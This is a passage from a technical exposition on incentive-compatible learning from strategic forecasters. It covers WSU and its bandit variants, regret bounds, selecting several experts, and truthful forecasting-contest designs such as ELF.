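The new totals still add up to 900. A's share has risen from 33.3% to 34.0%, and C's has fallen to 32.5%. Multiplicative weights would have produced shares within about 0.02 percentage points of these, but the two rules differ far more in the incentives they give the experts.

Mortazavi and colleagues noticed that the formula matches ML-Prod, an earlier algorithm for honest experts, when every expert has the same learning rate. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* describes the honest full-information rules as variants of the same Prod family. Freeman and colleagues' new contribution was the link to betting, which explains why the rule is truthful.

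WSU doesn't protect the learner from collusion. If A and B both report 0.7, they get back a total of 68.0 points, compared with 67.8 if they had reported honestly. They would gain the same 0.2 points if the outcome were 0. Chun and Shachter found this arbitrage in rules that compare each expert with a weighted average.

### Why the regret stays small

The proof for multiplicative weights tracks the total weight as it shrinks. Under WSU the total never changes, so its proof can track the best expert's share directly.

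1. Let Lₜ be the best expert's loss in round t minus the learner's expected loss when it picks an expert at random by share. The best expert's share starts at 1/K, and each round multiplies it by 1 − ηLₜ.
2. No share can exceed 1. The product of all these factors is therefore at most K, and taking logarithms gives Σₜ ln(1 − ηLₜ) ≤ ln K.
3. For any x up to ½, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². Since Lₜ lies between −1 and 1, this applies whenever η is at most ½, and it gives −η Σₜ Lₜ − η² Σₜ Lₜ² ≤ ln K.
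4. Dividing by η and rearranging gives −Σₜ Lₜ ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Lₜ².
5. The left side is the learner's total expected loss minus the best expert's total loss, which is the regret. Each Lₜ² is at most 1, so the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT.

The regret bound for multiplicative weights has the same two terms, so the same choice of η, √(ln K / T), makes it 2√(T ln K). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.015 and the regret is at most about 303, or 0.03 per round. Because honest reporting is optimal, the bound also applies to belief regret.

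A learner that doesn't know T in advance can guess a small value, then double it and restart whenever that many rounds have passed. According to Freeman and colleagues, this raises the bound only by a constant factor. If each restart resets the shares to equal, the report just before a restart has no effect on the next share, so a myopic expert loses nothing by lying in that round.

The bound is loose when losses are small, because step 5 replaces every Lₜ² with 1. Sadeghi and Fazel use the actual losses instead and show that the regret is at most (ln K)/η plus η times the sum of the learner's and the best expert's total losses. If the learner and the best expert each lose about 0.1 a round in the same example, the best choice of η lowers the bound from 303 to about 136. To choose that η, the learner would have to know those totals roughly in advance.

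### Selecting one expert or averaging

So far the learner has picked one expert at random and adopted its report. It could instead forecast the weighted average of the reports, q. The experts' incentives would stay the same, because the weight update doesn't depend on how the learner turns the reports into its own forecast.

Averaging is never worse under quadratic loss. For either outcome y,

Σ πᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (q − y)² + Σ πᵢ(pᵢ − q)²

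The left side is the expected loss from picking an expert at random. The first term on the right is the loss from averaging, and the second is the spread of the reports. In the worked round, picking an expert at random has an expected loss of 0.23, while the average forecast of 0.567 has a loss of 0.188. The difference, 0.042, would be the same if the outcome had been 0. The more the experts disagree, the more the learner gains by averaging. The regret bound holds whether the learner averages or picks at random.

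Selecting one expert makes sense when reports can't be combined, for example when the experts recommend different actions, or when the learner pays for only one forecast. In the second case, the learner doesn't see the other reports and can't calculate ℓ̄, so WSU must be modified.

### The faster rate that WSU gives up

When experts are honest and the loss is quadratic, Hedge with averaging achieves the much smaller regret of order ln K. Its regret is at most (ln K)/η for any η up to ½. With ten experts and η = ½, this bound is 4.6, compared with 303 for WSU over 10,000 rounds.

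The reason is exp-concavity, which means that exp(−ηℓ(p, y)) is a concave function of the forecast p. Quadratic loss has this property when η is at most ½, as *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) notes. In each round, Hedge multiplies the total weight by the average of the experts' factors exp(−ηℓᵢ). By concavity, that average is at most exp(−η × the loss of the average forecast). After T rounds, the total weight is at most K × exp(−ηL), where L is the learner's total loss. Comparing this bound with the best expert's weight, as in the proof for multiplicative weights, gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η, which does not grow with T. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) credits this guarantee to Kivinen and Warmuth (1999).

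WSU can't copy this by keeping η at ½. Suppose ten experts start with equal shares. Expert A always reports 1, the other nine always report 0, and the outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A is the best expert, right 60% of the time. Yet after five rounds its share under WSU has fallen from 10% to 9.4%, and it keeps falling. Once A's share is small, a wrong forecast roughly halves it and a right one multiplies it by only about 1.5, so one of each cuts it by about a quarter. The learner ends up forecasting nearly 0 every round, and its loss exceeds A's by about one unit every five rounds.

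Under Hedge, a correct forecast exactly cancels the effect of a wrong one on the ratio of A's weight to its rivals', and A has more than half of the total weight after 25 rounds. WSU has the same problem at any fixed η when an expert with little weight has an advantage of less than about η/2 per round. It needs a lower η in longer games, which increases the term (ln K)/η.

But Hedge's fast rate assumes honest reports, and η = ½ is far too high to keep experts honest. Frongillo and colleagues proved that experts misreport by at most 4η, but at η = ½ that limit is 2, which rules out nothing. An expert with a small share and a belief of 0.5, whose rivals all report 0, would do best to report about 0.66. That adds about 0.025 to its expected quadratic loss, so about 180 such rounds would add as much loss as the entire regret bound of 4.6. If η is small enough to keep reports close to beliefs,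 (ln K)/η again grows like √T.

In 2020, Freeman and colleagues asked whether any incentive-compatible rule could achieve regret better than √T for losses like the quadratic. Sadeghi and Fazel still listed the problem as unsolved in 2023. Komiyama and colleagues' 2025 rule is truthful even for forward-looking experts, but its regret is of order √(TK) log T, worse than WSU's. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have found a truthful rule with regret of order ln K or proved that none exists.

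A narrower open question is whether WSU's bound is too loose when the learner averages. Freeman and colleagues suspect it is, because the averaging version did considerably better on real football forecasts than the bound implies.

### Selecting several experts at once

Many competitions reward more than one forecaster. For example, the top eight entrants in Kaggle's 2023 contest to predict US college basketball results won money. Sadeghi and Fazel study a learner that selects m of the K experts in each round, while each expert tries to maximise its chance of being selected. They consider two ways to value the selected group.

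The modular value is 1 minus the group's average loss. Each expert contributes the same amount whoever else is in the group.

The submodular value is 1 minus the product of the members' losses. It is high if at least one member is accurate, so an extra expert adds less to a group that is already good. With the losses of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.49 from the worked round, expert C would add 0.51 to an empty group but 0.02 to a group containing only A. Sadeghi and Fazel's example is a computer cache with room for m files, where each expert predicts which file a user will request next. The cache succeeds if any of the selected experts is right.

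#### Treating every group as one expert

The obvious method is to run WSU with each group treated as a single "expert". With the modular value, this keeps individual experts honest, because an expert's chance of selection is linear in its own loss, with the same slope after either outcome. That chance is the total share of all the groups that contain the expert.

Keeping a weight for each group of experts scales poorly, because the learner must update every weight in every round. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 experts from 20, and about 75 million ways to choose 5 from 100. Regret also grows, to the order of √(mT ln(K/m)). For 5 experts out of 100 and 10,000 rounds, the WSU bound is about 852.

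#### Adding noise

For the modular value, Follow the Perturbed Leader takes less computation and only has to keep K running totals. In each round, the learner adds a random number multiplied by a noise scale σ to each expert's total past loss, then selects the m experts with the lowest results. With σ = √(T / ln(K/m)) and suitable noise, Sadeghi and Fazel prove regret of order √(T ln(K/m)), without the extra factor of √m.

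This rule is only approximately truthful, and how close it comes depends on the shape of the noise. An expert gets into the group if its noise falls below a cut-off, which depends on the outcome because the rivals' losses do. For an expert with belief b, the best report p satisfies

p = b / (b + (1 − b)A)

where A compares how likely the noise is to land right at the cut-off after outcome 0 and after outcome 1. If A is 1, the best report is the belief. The outcome and the report together can move the cut-off by at most 2, so the designer needs noise whose density changes by a limited factor over that distance.

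Laplace noise has this property because its density falls by a constant factor with each equal step away from zero. It keeps the best report within 2/(σ − 2) of the belief, or about 0.036 for 5 experts out of 100 over 10,000 rounds. Gaussian noise lacks the property because its density falls by a larger factor with each step, so A has no upper limit for an expert who is far behind. That expert has almost no chance of selection and little to gain from lying, but a guarantee for every expert must still cover this case.

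Sadeghi and Fazel's guarantee has the better order of growth but is worse at this scale. Their proof includes a term of 8T/(σ − 2) for the effect of misreporting, or about 1,430 in this example, which alone exceeds the full bound of 852 for the method with 75 million weights. That term covers the worst case, but if beliefs are accurate on average, a report that is off by 0.036 adds only about 0.0013 to the expected loss per round, or 13 over the whole game.

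#### Filling the places one at a time

For the submodular value, Sadeghi and Fazel build on an older greedy method. The learner runs m copies of WSU, one for each place in the group. The copies pick experts in turn, and each scores an expert by how much that expert would add to those already picked.

Finding the best group under diminishing returns is too hard to compute in general, even with all the losses known, so the benchmark is a fraction of the best fixed group's value. The greedy method's fraction is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Sadeghi and Fazel's refined version, online distorted greedy, raises it to 1 − c/e. The curvature c ranges from 0 for a modular value to 1 for the strongest diminishing returns. The improvement is tiny for the value used here, because an expert adds almost nothing to a group that already contains everyone else. This makes c close to 1 unless there are very few experts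 or all of them are very poor.

This method's regret is of order √(mT ln K), which is smaller than the m√(T ln K) obtained by adding up m separate WSU bounds. The scores of the selected experts in one round sum to at most 1, so the total across all copies and rounds is at most T. This makes the bound that depends on actual losses smaller for each copy.

In the published version of their paper, Sadeghi and Fazel describe distorted greedy as incentive-compatible only for the modular value, and recommend the plain greedy method for the submodular one. An earlier version described distorted greedy as incentive-compatible for both. Even with the modular value, a small incentive to misreport, of the order of η, can remain. Each copy rewards honesty, but the learner redraws when two copies pick the same expert, so an expert's chance of appearing somewhere in the group is not quite linear in the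 copies' shares.

The problem is much larger with the submodular value, and it also affects the plain greedy method. The copy that fills the second place multiplies each expert's loss by the loss of the expert in the first place. Sadeghi and Fazel argue that this factor can't affect incentives because no expert controls it, but it does affect them because it depends on the outcome. Suppose the learner selects two experts from a large pool with equal shares, and one expert believes 0.5 while all the others report 0.9. The expert in the first place then has a loss of 0.01 if the outcome is 1 and 0.81 if it is 0, so accuracy matters far more for the second place when the outcome is 0. Taking into account its chances of selection for both places, the expert's best report is about 0.36, however small η is.

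Multiplicative weights fails for a similar reason: the rivals' losses change how much an expert's own loss counts. Treating every pair as one expert doesn't avoid the problem, because a pair's loss is also a product.

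## Choosing weights when only the selected expert's forecast is seen

Suppose a forecasting agency hires one forecaster for each event and pays them a fixed $1,000 to research the question. The forecaster forms a belief only after doing the research, then reports it. The others do no research and report nothing. Mortazavi and colleagues use this example to motivate bandit feedback, in which the agency learns only the selected expert's loss each round. Every expert wants to be selected in the next round.

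Freeman and colleagues adapted WSU to bandit feedback and kept it truthful, but their regret bound grows like T^(2/3). Ordinary bandit algorithms achieve √T with honest experts. *PRODuctive bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) closed this gap for myopic experts.

### Estimating losses the learner did not see

The standard remedy for missing losses is importance weighting. If the learner selects expert i with probability sᵢ, it uses the estimate

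estimated loss of i = ℓᵢ / sᵢ if it selected i, and 0 if it did not

The estimate is correct on average, because sᵢ × ℓᵢ/sᵢ = ℓᵢ, but it can be far off in any one round. If an expert has a 2% chance of selection and a loss of 0.5, its estimated loss is 25 when the learner selects it and 0 otherwise. The average of the squared estimate is ℓᵢ²/sᵢ, or 12.5 here, while the square of the true loss is 0.25.

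Exp3, the classic bandit algorithm, is Hedge with these estimates in place of the losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) bounds its regret by √(2TK ln K) when experts are honest. A later algorithm removes the logarithm, giving regret of order √(TK). No learner can guarantee regret below √(TK)/20, because every learner selects at least one expert no more than T/K times. That is too few observations to tell whether this expert is better than the rest by about √(K/T) per round, and missing such an advantage for T rounds adds about √(TK) to the regret.

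Exp3 is no more truthful than Hedge, and dividing an expert's loss by a small selection probability makes the distortion worse. With η = 0.01, an expert with a 2% chance of selection in effect faces a learning rate of 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. At that rate, an expert whose belief is 80% would report about 85%.

### Why the estimates break WSU

WSU has the straight-line update that honesty requires, so the obvious idea is to put the estimates into WSU. Suppose the learner does this and selects experts with probabilities equal to their shares, πᵢ. The weighted average of the estimates is then just ℓᵢ, the loss it observed, and the selected expert's new share is

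πᵢ × (1 − η(ℓᵢ/πᵢ − ℓᵢ)) = πᵢ − η(1 − πᵢ)ℓᵢ

When an expert's share is small, the deduction is about ηℓᵢ regardless of the share's exact size, so it can exceed the share. Suppose experts A, B and C have shares of 60%, 38% and 2%, and η is 0.1. If the learner selects C and C's loss is 0.5, C's share drops by 4.9 percentage points to −2.9%, which in betting terms means that C loses more than it owned. A's and B's shares rise to 63% and 39.9%. The shares still add up to 100%, but the learner can't select an expert with negative probability.

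Hedge's weights stay positive because it multiplies them by an exponential. If WSU did the same, its update would no longer be linear in the losses.

### Keeping every expert in play

Freeman and colleagues solve the problem by keeping every expert's chance of selection from getting too close to zero. Their rule, Weighted-Score Update with Uniform Exploration (WSU-UX), has three steps in each round.

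1. The learner selects expert i with probability sᵢ = (1 − γ)πᵢ + γ/K, where γ is the exploration rate.
2. The selected expert reports. Once the outcome is known, the learner divides that expert's loss by sᵢ and sets every other estimate to zero.
3. The learner applies the WSU update to the shares πᵢ, using these estimates.

Every expert now has at least a γ/K chance of selection, so no estimate exceeds K/γ. Freeman and colleagues require ηK/γ ≤ ½, so one bad round can at most halve an expert's share. A limit of 1 would keep shares from going negative, but the stricter limit lets them reuse the logarithm inequality from the WSU proof.

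Honesty remains optimal. The selected expert's new share is

πᵢ − η × (πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/sᵢ) × ℓᵢ

and everything that multiplies ℓᵢ depends only on earlier rounds, so the argument for WSU still applies. The rivals' losses don't enter the formula at all, because the learner never saw them. Nor can any expert influence the uniform part, γ/K. Experts who have to settle on a report before they know whether the learner will select them have the same incentive, because the average update over the random selection is exactly WSU.

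### Where the extra regret comes from

The regret proof again follows the best expert's share, and it gives

regret ≤ γT + (ln K)/η + ηKT/γ + 2ηKT

The first term is the extra loss from exploring. The second and fourth have counterparts in the analysis of Exp3. The third term, ηKT/γ, weakens the bound most. In the proof for WSU, the inequality for logarithms left an error of η times the square of the best expert's loss relative to the average. Here the error involves the square of an estimate instead, and that square can average as much as K/γ if the best expert has a tiny share.

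Exp3's bound also contains squared estimates, but it averages them over all experts, weighted by share. An expert that is rarely selected has a large squared estimate and a small share, and the two cancel: Σ πᵢ × (1/πᵢ) = K. Mortazavi and colleagues attribute the difference to where each proof approximates. Under Hedge, the logarithm of an expert's weight records its estimated losses exactly, and the error is in the total weight. Under WSU, the total is always 1, so the error is in the best expert's share.

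Raising γ reduces the third term but increases the first. Setting γ = √(ηK) makes them equal, and balancing their sum against (ln K)/η gives regret of order T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). Freeman and colleagues' exact bound is 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, their settings are γ ≈ 0.083 and η ≈ 0.0007, and the bound is about 6,655. This is a weak guarantee, since the regret cannot exceed 10,000. Choosing η to minimise the four-term bound lowers it to about 4,300, more than six times Exp3's bound of 679.

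Two findings suggested that the proof might be too pessimistic. The third term disappears if the best expert never has any loss, and when Freeman and colleagues tested WSU-UX on football forecasts, it did only slightly worse than Exp3. They left open whether a better proof would close the gap.

### No setting rescues WSU-UX

Mortazavi and colleagues showed that a better proof can't improve the rate for WSU-UX. For every η and γ that meet Freeman and colleagues' conditions, and for T large enough, they constructed a sequence of losses, with only two experts, on which the algorithm's regret is at least of order T^(2/3).

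Some settings of η and γ fail on a simple sequence in which A always has a loss of 0 and B always has a loss of 1. If η is below T^(−2/3), the learner takes on the order of 1/η rounds, which is more than T^(2/3), to move away from B. If γ is above T^(−1/3), the learner keeps selecting B at least a fraction γ/2 of the time, for a total loss of at least γT/2.

For all other settings, the sequence has two phases. In the first 1% of rounds, A has a loss of 1 and B has a loss of 0. In the remaining 99%, A has a loss of 0 and B has a loss of 1, so A is by far the better expert overall.

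By the middle of the first phase, A's share is close to zero and the learner selects it almost only through exploration, with a probability of about γ/2. Each time it selects A, the estimated loss is about 2/γ, and A's share falls by a fraction of about 2η/γ. Rare, large cuts reduce a share more than frequent, small ones with the same total. For example, two cuts of 10% leave 81% of a share, while one cut of 20% leaves 80%. A therefore starts the second phase with a smaller share than its losses justify. The learner takes longer to return to it, and almost every round of delay adds a loss of 1.

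The difficult part of the proof is showing that A's share recovers, because regret must be measured against an expert that the learner nearly abandoned. Mortazavi and colleagues first show that A's share is very unlikely to fall below a certain level in the first phase. They then count how many times the learner must select B and see it fail before A's share doubles.

Their final bound has the same form as the main terms of the upper bound, with positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃:

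regret ≥ c₁/η + c₂ηKT/γ + c₃γT

The product of the three terms is c₁c₂c₃KT², which doesn't depend on η or γ. Three positive numbers with a fixed product add up to at least three times the cube root of that product. So for any η and γ, the regret is at least 3(c₁c₂c₃K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

"Large enough" can mean about 1.4 trillion rounds, because at the smallest η in the two-phase case, one step of the proof requires T^(1/3) to be at least 400 ln T. The constants are probably loose, but the theorem describes long-run growth, so it doesn't conflict with good results over a football season of 267 games.

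It also applies only to WSU-UX, because the proof depends on the shares that this update produces. Mortazavi and colleagues left open whether another truthful rule could reach √T, though they regarded WSU-UX as the natural candidate because so few updates are truthful.

### Discounting the losses of rarely selected experts

Honesty requires the update to be a straight line, but any downward-sloping line works, as *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, the earlier version of Zimmert and Marinov's paper, explains. The designer can choose the line's slope and starting point, provided that neither depends on the current report.

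Zimmert and Marinov's smallest change to WSU-UX uses this freedom to discount the observed loss before dividing by the selection probability:

discounted loss = ℓᵢ × (1 − η/sᵢ)

The discount is largest for the experts that the learner rarely selects, whose shares WSU-UX cuts too deeply. On average it lowers the best expert's estimated loss by ηℓᵢ/sᵢ per round. The error it needs to offset is at most ηℓᵢ²/sᵢ, which is no larger than the discount because losses don't exceed 1. The other experts' discounts add only about ηK per round to the regret bound, so the regret falls to the order of √(TK ln K).

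The theorem in both versions of the paper sets γ = ηK/2. This appears to be a slip, since the condition ηK/γ ≤ ½ requires γ ≥ 2ηK. With the smaller γ, an expert's chance of selection could fall below η, which would make the discounted loss negative and reward that expert for a worse forecast. The proof still works with γ = 2ηK and gives regret of at most (ln K)/η + 6ηKT, or 2√(6TK ln K) with the best η.

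### Removing the division

A second rule, LB-Prod, uses the observed loss as it is, without dividing by anything. It is easiest to describe as a bet:

1. The selected expert i pays ηπᵢℓᵢ of its share into a pot.
2. The learner divides the pot among all the experts, including i, in proportion to the squares of their shares.

In the example that gave C a share of −2.9%, C now pays 0.1 percentage points into the pot. Its share falls from 2% to 1.9%, while A and B rise to 60.07% and 38.03%. An expert can't lose more than a fraction η of its share in one round, so all shares stay positive for any η below 1, and the learner doesn't need to explore at random. The selected expert's new share is

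πᵢ − ηπᵢℓᵢ × (1 − πᵢ² / Σⱼ πⱼ²)

which is a straight line in its own loss, so honesty is optimal.

The squares make the rule fair to the leading experts. An expert with a large share contributes more to the pot each time the learner selects it, and the learner also selects it more often, so its average contribution per round is ηπᵢ²ℓᵢ. If all the experts are equally accurate, dividing the pot in proportion to the squared shares gives each of them back, on average, exactly what it contributed. Dividing it in proportion to the shares themselves would gradually reduce the leader's share even if the leader was as accurate as everyone else.

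On average over the random selection, expert i's share changes by a fraction −ηπᵢ(ℓᵢ − c), where c is the same for all experts. Each expert in effect has its own learning rate, ηπᵢ, which is low for experts the learner rarely selects. LB-Prod therefore doesn't have to inflate their losses to make up for the rounds in which their forecasts aren't seen.

Zimmert and Marinov derived LB-Prod from an existing algorithm that does use importance weighting, together with a penalty, called a log barrier, that keeps shares away from zero. The penalty multiplies each estimate by the expert's share, which cancels the division. For this reason they call LB-Prod only "arguably" free of importance weighting. The proof bounds its regret by

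2 + (K ln T)/η + 2ηT/(1 − η)

and η = √(K ln T / (2T)) makes this of order √(TK ln T).

The third rule, TS-Prod, lies between the other two. It effectively divides the loss by the square root of the selection probability, after subtracting a correction that doesn't depend on the report. Its regret is of order √(TK), and it can be used without knowing T in advance. In easier conditions, where each expert's losses come from a fixed distribution and one expert is best on average, the regret grows only like ln T, with a larger constant when the next-best experts are nearly as good.

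### The price of truthfulness for myopic experts

The table gives the guarantees for ten experts and 10,000 rounds. The figure for discounted WSU-UX uses γ = 2ηK.

| Rule | Reports seen per round | Truthful for myopic experts | Order of regret | Bound for K = 10, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSU | All | Yes | √(T ln K) | 303 |
| Exp3 | One | No | √(TK ln K) | 679 |
| WSU-UX | One | Yes | T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3) | 6,655 |
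| WSU-UX, discounted losses | One | Yes | √(TK ln K) | 2,351 |
| LB-Prod | One | Yes | √(TK ln T) | 2,815 |
| TS-Prod | One | Yes | √(TK) | Constant not stated |

The difference in rates matters more in longer games. Over a million rounds, the bounds rise to about 143,000 for WSU-UX and about 23,500 for the discounted version.

TS-Prod's regret bound is within a constant factor of the lower bound of √(TK)/20, which holds even for honest experts. Zimmert and Marinov therefore settle the question that Freeman and colleagues raised. For myopic experts, ensuring truthful reports does not worsen the rate at which regret grows under bandit feedback. The constants may still differ. For the problem size in the table, the truthful rules' regret bounds are three to four times as large as Exp3's, but these are only upper limits, and the rules may perform much more similarly in practice.

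Limited feedback increases regret more than requiring truthfulness does. WSU's regret depends on K only through √(ln K), while the regret of any rule that sees one report per round grows at least in proportion to √K. An agency with a hundred forecasters would gain a lot from collecting all their reports, if it could afford to.

The guarantees also assume that the experts' losses don't depend on whom the learner selected earlier. Honest reporting rules out one such dependence, because honest experts don't adjust their reports to past selections. But in the agency example, losses could still depend on past selections if forecasters get better with practice, or go out of business when nobody hires them. The regret bound would then compare the agency's losses with those the experts had under its own selections, not with what the best of them might have achieved with steady work.

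Forward-looking experts are a harder case. The first truthful bandit rule for them, by Komiyama and colleagues, has regret of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T.

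## Forecasters who compete for a final prize or plan many rounds ahead

WSU and the truthful bandit rules protect a learner from misreporting only when experts look just one round ahead. Each outcome also shifts weight among an expert's rivals, which affects how fast the expert's own share will grow later. An expert who plans ahead can therefore gain by moving its report towards the outcome after which extra share will be most valuable. Planning matters most when experts earn nothing until the end, as in a forecasting contest with a single prize. Work on such contests led to the exactly truthful rules for forward-looking experts.

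### When the highest total score wins

Contests usually score every forecast with a proper rule and give the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score. Under a proper rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, but honesty may not maximize their chance of winning the prize.

Frongillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters and one event that has probability 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the event happens, their quadratic losses are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.81, and Bob wins. If it doesn't, Charlie wins. Alice never wins the prize, even though she reports the true probability. If she reports 1 instead, she beats Bob whenever the event happens, so her chance of winning rises from zero to one half.

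Forecasters who nearly agree face the same temptation. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report their beliefs, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. If she reports anything above 90% instead, she wins if it happens, which raises her chance of winning from 20% to 80% by her own estimate.

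Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must pick its winner partly by chance to make honesty the only best policy for every forecaster, so a better way of adding up the scores won't help. Without chance, each report gives a forecaster a fixed list of outcomes under which she wins. There are finitely many such lists and infinitely many possible beliefs, so some different reports must give her the same list and serve her equally well.

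Contestants do act on these incentives. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician, won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results against more than 440 competitors. He forecast both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, a page from his employer, Battelle. According to *wisdom of week 20* (2017), a blog that reprints part of his interview with Kaggle, he simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, the paid places. He put his chance of a prize at 15% with his honest forecasts and 25% with the optimised ones. Some of that gain came from the rules, which allowed two entries, since the 25% was for a pair.

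Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find similar incentives in tournaments on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where only the top few places earn money. They add that contestants ranked against each other have a reason to withhold useful information.

Exaggerated forecasts don't always hurt the organiser. A 2013 study by Lichtendahl and others found that, in a common model of shared and private information, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues cite this result but respond that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average and can take advantage of honest reports.

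### Whether more events make contestants honest

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the problem does not always fade for the best forecaster in a competition as the number of events grows. Many people in the field have assumed that it does, because luck matters less over more events.

In an example from Monroe and colleagues, one outcome of every event is much likelier than the other, with a chance of, say, 90%. One forecaster knows which outcome is likelier, and the others know nothing and believe 50%. If everyone reports honestly, the informed forecaster wins as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out the unlikely way. If she reports 70% instead, her expected score is lower, but she wins as long as fewer than 40% do. They call this hedging.

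They prove that, under conditions this example meets with 32 or more events, if the other forecasters are nearly honest, a forecaster does better by hedging than by making any report close to the truth. There is therefore no equilibrium in which everyone is nearly honest, however many events the organiser adds.

The informed forecaster gains very little by hedging, though. With 32 events and honest rivals, she loses about one contest in 1,200 if she is honest and one in 180,000 if she hedges, so she may not bother. But if she does hedge, everyone who relies on her forecasts sees 70% where she believes 90%, and the organiser loses far more than she gains.

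Monroe and colleagues also found that contestants are nearly honest when two forecasters are about equally good and are unsure enough about each other's reports and about the outcomes. A forecaster's chance of winning, plotted against her score on one event, follows an S-shaped curve. Near the middle the curve is almost straight, so maximising her chance of winning is nearly the same as maximising her expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. The curve bends at either end, where forecasters who are far ahead or far behind have reasons to hedge or gamble.

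In this balanced case, the largest gap between report and belief shrinks roughly like 1 over the fourth root of the number of events. However, the balance is harder to keep with more events. If one forecaster is slightly better, her expected lead grows in proportion to the number of events, while the random variation in the totals grows only like the square root of that number, so she is eventually clearly ahead.

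With more than two contestants, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to push even skilled forecasters to exaggerate. They suggest that organisers show less on the leaderboard, so that fewer contestants know they are far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that the best forecaster still usually wins when contestants misreport, which would make the rule tolerable for choosing whom to hire but poor for collecting probabilities.

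### A lottery for each event

Witkowski and colleagues designed a truthful contest, the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. For a single event and K forecasters, it draws the winner at random, with these chances:

chance of i = (1/K) × (1 − ℓᵢ + the average loss of the other forecasters)

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls according to how they compare with the rest. The chances always add up to 1, and they are never negative because losses lie between 0 and 1.

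This is close to the bet behind WSU with equal stakes, and for the same reason, honest reporting is a forecaster's only optimal strategy under a strictly proper loss. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because with only one prize, every contestant wants the highest possible chance of winning it.

In the three-forecaster example, Alice now has a 38.7% chance of winning if she reports honestly, whichever outcome occurs. Bob and Charlie each average 30.7%. If Alice reported 1, her chance would fall to 30.3%.

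An organiser who uses ELF needs to check identities, because ELF doesn't protect against people who enter twice. If Alice could submit her honest forecast under two names, her combined chance of winning would rise to 55.3%. Sempere and Lawsen describe a related trick, in which a forecaster creates puppet accounts that forecast badly to make her look good by comparison.

A single lottery is also a poor way to find the best forecaster, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/K. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster would lose at least 98% of the time. Averaging the chances over many events doesn't raise this limit. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event when a contest has many. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points wins the prize. They call this version I-ELF, but Frongillo and colleagues call it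 ELF, which is the name used from here on.

It is truthful because of how a forecaster's loss on one event affects her chance of the prize when the results of all the other lotteries are held fixed. A lower loss raises her chance of winning that event's point and lowers all her rivals' chances equally. Winning the point is never worse for her than a rival winning it. Her chance of the prize is therefore a linear function of her loss on the event, with a slope that depends on the other lotteries.

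This argument requires belief independence, meaning that the forecaster thinks neither the outcome of one event nor her rivals' reports on it carry any information about other events. Otherwise the slope could differ between outcomes. She may still believe that her rivals know more than she does about the event itself.

### How many events each contest needs

Frongillo and colleagues compare contests by how many events each needs to guarantee, with high probability, a winner whose accuracy is within ε of the best forecaster's. They measure accuracy by the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities.

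The figures in the table are for 100 forecasters, a gap of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05. Each one is a number of independent events proven to be enough.

| Contest rule | Honesty | Events that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Assumed | 1,520 |
| ELF, bound by Witkowski and colleagues | Exact | 17.6 million |
| ELF, bound by Frongillo and colleagues | Exact | 444,000 |
| Hedge | Approximate | 166,000 |

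The first figure is 2 ln(K/δ)/ε², where δ is the failure probability. It grows only logarithmically with the number of forecasters, and no rule can achieve a slower order of growth, even when the forecasters are honest.

The original ELF bound is 2(K − 1)²/ε² × ln(4(K − 1)/δ). Its proof allowed each lottery to vary as much as a coin flip, but with 100 forecasters nobody has more than a 2% chance of winning any one point, so the totals vary much less. Frongillo and colleagues used this to replace 2(K − 1)² with 5(K − 1), which divides the bound by about 40 for 100 forecasters.

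The remaining factor of K comes from ELF itself. If one perfect forecaster competes with 99 who are always certain of the wrong answer, she wins each point with a chance of 2%, and each of the others wins it with a chance of just under 1%. After 100 events she expects two points, but on average nearly two of her 99 rivals will have four or more. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for large K, ELF needs at least ¼K ln K events in cases like this. The same lower bound holds for every truthful and symmetric contest that awards one point per event, independently of the other events.

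These requirements are demanding for real contests. Frongillo and colleagues count 2,278 events in the 2017 Kaggle contest, one for each possible pairing of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament among 68 teams has only 67 games. A gap of 0.1 is also a modest goal, since someone whose every forecast is off by 0.31 is within 0.1 of a perfect score on this measure. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would multiply every figure in the table by 100.

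### Smoothing the choice of winner

The highest-score rule distorts reports because a tiny change in one report can decide the whole contest. Machine learning has a standard remedy for this kind of sensitivity. Follow-the-regularised-leader chooses the experts' shares by adding up their scores and subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few of them. Writing Sᵢ for expert i's total score and πᵢ for its share, the rule picks the shares that maximise

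η × Σᵢ πᵢSᵢ − R(π)

where R is the penalty. If R is Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, the result is Hedge, and each expert's share is proportional to exp(ηSᵢ). A contest can use these shares as the chances of winning. As η grows, Hedge turns into the highest-score rule.

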